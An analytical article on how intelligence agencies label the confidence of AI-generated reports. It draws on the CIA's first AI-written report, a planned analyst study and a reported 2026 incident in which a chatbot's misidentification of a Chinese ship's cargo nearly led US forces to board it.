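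Hughes and colleagues discuss the risk that uncertainty can be lost in the same way when one AI model's output becomes another's input. Suppose one model translates an intercepted message, a second summarises the translation and a third decides whether the summary describes an arms shipment. If each model is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and any error makes the final answer wrong, that answer is right about 73% of the time. The third model's confidence score may still be 90%, because it doesn't account for errors in the first two steps. Hughes and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects next. The new data then has the same bias, which raises the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

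AI could also help to preserve caveats. *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that analysts use AI tools to record each step of their work in a log that others can search and audit, so that the analysis itself becomes the product and a summary matters less. The log would be useful after a mistake, and to anyone who scores the judgements later. It would help an official less during a crisis, because a caveat deep in a long log is hard to find, so the few caveats that could change the decision still have to appear beside the judgement.

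### A planned American study of analysts

*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes a planned study of how analysts interpret uncertainty in AI outputs. The researchers, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, intend to interview analysts at four national laboratories whose work informs high-stakes decisions. The analysts will first explain how they handle uncertainty now. They will then look at outputs from AI models that show uncertainty in different formats, and discuss how they interpret each one and which they prefer.

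The study was still awaiting ethical approval when the report came out in July 2025. The laboratory's page for Dreslin and Baweja's report, from the same month, also describes the interviews as planned and gives no results. The question is a good one, but neither document provides evidence to answer it.

The interviews could show whether analysts misunderstand a format, or whether they and the engineers who build the systems mean different things by "uncertainty". They can't establish which format leads to better judgements, because people may prefer a display that misleads them. Dreslin and Baweja recognise this and suggest a later experiment to measure trust, reliance and accuracy under each format. They also note that their sample will be small and that analysts at national laboratories may differ from those elsewhere.

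In another British proposal, Hughes and colleagues call for a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence. But Dreslin and Baweja's review of earlier research cites interviews with 12 expert decision-makers, which suggested that certificates raise novices' trust in AI and may lower experts' trust if they look like marketing. Like a confidence label, an accreditation mark could reassure the officials who know least about AI, even about a judgement that falls outside anything the accreditors tested.

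### The CIA's first AI-generated report

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

The best-known claim about this report, that no human took part in it, comes from Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), which adds that the report "may be" the first of its kind. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a Politico article, calls the report fully autonomous. Defense One, whose reporter photographed Ellis at the event, says only that the CIA used AI to generate it. Even "written without human involvement" leaves open whether a person chose the question, selected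 the sources or approved the text before anyone else read it.

Neither Defense One nor Semafor says what the report was about, who read it, or whether it stated a confidence level. The episode is therefore evidence that the CIA is willing to let a machine write a report, but not that the report was accurate or that anyone relied on it.

Ellis's plans for AI "coworkers" affect confidence labels more directly. The CIA intends to build these tools into all its platforms for analysts within two years, according to Semafor. Ellis said that they would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis, but would not do the analysts' thinking. Drafting a key judgement is hard to separate from thinking, though, because it involves choosing a word such as "likely" or "almost certainly". An analyst with a deadline may keep whichever word is in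 the AI's draft.

A program could usefully check drafts against the standards. It could easily catch a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence, which Directive 203 forbids, or a judgement with no term of likelihood. But it is much easier for a program to confirm that "likely" appears in the right place than to tell whether the chance is between 55% and 80%. If agencies automate the first check and have no record for the second, more of their reports will look properly calibrated without being so.

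CIA analysts are already experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI insights, according to Ellis in The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. The article lists what level of confidence should accompany a machine's findings as one of the practical questions agencies now face. It reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. None of these accounts identifies a standard confidence label that an agency attaches to these products.

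### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI error had nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to CNN, an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme had circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran.

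Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of an analyst at US Special Operations Command who entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report and sent it out.

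The military had aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to intercept and board the ship when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the identification was wrong. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

The story relies on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't check the central claim that the identification was false. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

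The retellings differ on who made the mistake. Ynetnews and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* attribute the misidentification to the chatbot, but the one-line summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. Both could be partly true, since the analyst chose the question, accepted the answer and sent the report.

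Neither Ynetnews nor Hindustan Times mentions a confidence level in describing how the analyst produced the report. The classified report could easily have included one that CNN's sources didn't mention. Without knowing whether it did, nobody can use the case to argue that confidence labels mislead readers, or that a missing label nearly caused a war.

The incident is better evidence about how readers treat report formats. According to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to treating a report in the standard format as reliable. That habit made sense when a person had to write each report, because the format was at least weak evidence that someone trained had worked through the material. A chatbot can produce the same headings and phrasing in seconds from an unchecked finding, so readers who still trust the format have much less reason to do so.

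This may also explain why the soldiers' commanders seem to have been much less suspicious than the British officials. The officials knew from the start of the exercise that their intelligence came from AI, but the Americans apparently learned this only when they examined the report. The Americans were also fighting a war, while the officials had time to talk. One incident and one exercise can't show which difference mattered more, but both cases fit the idea that people scrutinise AI findings when they know AI was involved.

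As with Iraq, the case doesn't show how often such errors happen, because correct readings of manifests don't get reported in the news. It also doesn't show that a person working alone would have done better. Dreslin and Baweja begin their report with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, although its transponder identified it as a commercial flight.

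### Which labels might have helped

The simplest label would have been a notice that the analyst had used AI. Judging by the British exercise, it might have led officials to ask for corroboration before aircraft took off. But such notices would work only while they are unusual. Once the CIA has built AI into every analytic platform, nearly every report could carry one, and the notice would give readers no more reason to check the false reports than the true ones.

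The notice would also have to distinguish between uses of AI. The analyst used it once to identify the cargo, which created the error, and once to format the report, which would have been fairly harmless if the finding had been right. "Prepared with AI assistance" applies equally to both uses, and would also apply to a report in which AI only corrected the spelling.

If the chatbot had given a probability of 55%, that would probably have stopped the operation, or at least delayed it. But chatbots often give high confidence to wrong answers, and a figure of 95% might have removed any remaining doubt about the identification. Asking the chatbot the same question several times would not have reliably caught the mistake, since it might have given the same wrong answer every time.

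Even if the 95% had been accurate, it would not have justified skipping the check. Suppose that boarding the wrong ship does 50 times as much harm as the delay needed to check the cargo properly, and that a check always reveals an error. An officer should then skip the check only if the identification has more than a 98% chance of being right. Given the risk of war, 50 is probably far too low. Most readers, though, would take 95% as permission to go ahead. For a decision this serious, it would have been safer to attach a rule to the number, such as requiring a specialist to confirm any identification that could lead to the use of force.

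A "high confidence" label would probably have done the most harm. Analytic confidence depends heavily on the sources, and this report drew on both signals intelligence and open sources, which looks like corroboration. The sources may have been genuine, but the chatbot drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a rating that mainly reflected the sourcing could have been high despite the error. The British officials' demand for corroboration has the same weakness if the machine that makes the claim also chooses and combines the evidence for it.

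To give the single rating that Hughes and colleagues propose, analysts would have needed a record of how well this chatbot identifies nuclear components from cargo manifests, which a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to have. Participants in their study asked how anyone could establish the credibility of a model with no track record on the task. If analysts had to give a rating, they might use the chatbot's score from another test, which would be worse than giving no rating. "Not tested on this task" would have been accurate and more useful to a commander than "moderate".

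The most helpful label would have described the weak point in words: "A chatbot identified the material from the manifest. No weapons specialist has checked it." An officer who read that would have known what to do next and whom to call. In laboratory studies, too, people caught more of a machine's errors when they had specific details to check. Dreslin and Baweja cite research suggesting that users benefit most from learning why a system is uncertain, not just that it is.

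An analyst who trusts a chatbot may not think to write such a sentence, and a second AI tool could remove it while tidying the format. The software would therefore have to record automatically which claims came from a model and whether a named person had checked them, and keep that record attached to each claim in every later version. Agencies would have to agree on a common rule for this. Experts cited by Hindustan Times say that different parts of the American government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying their output.
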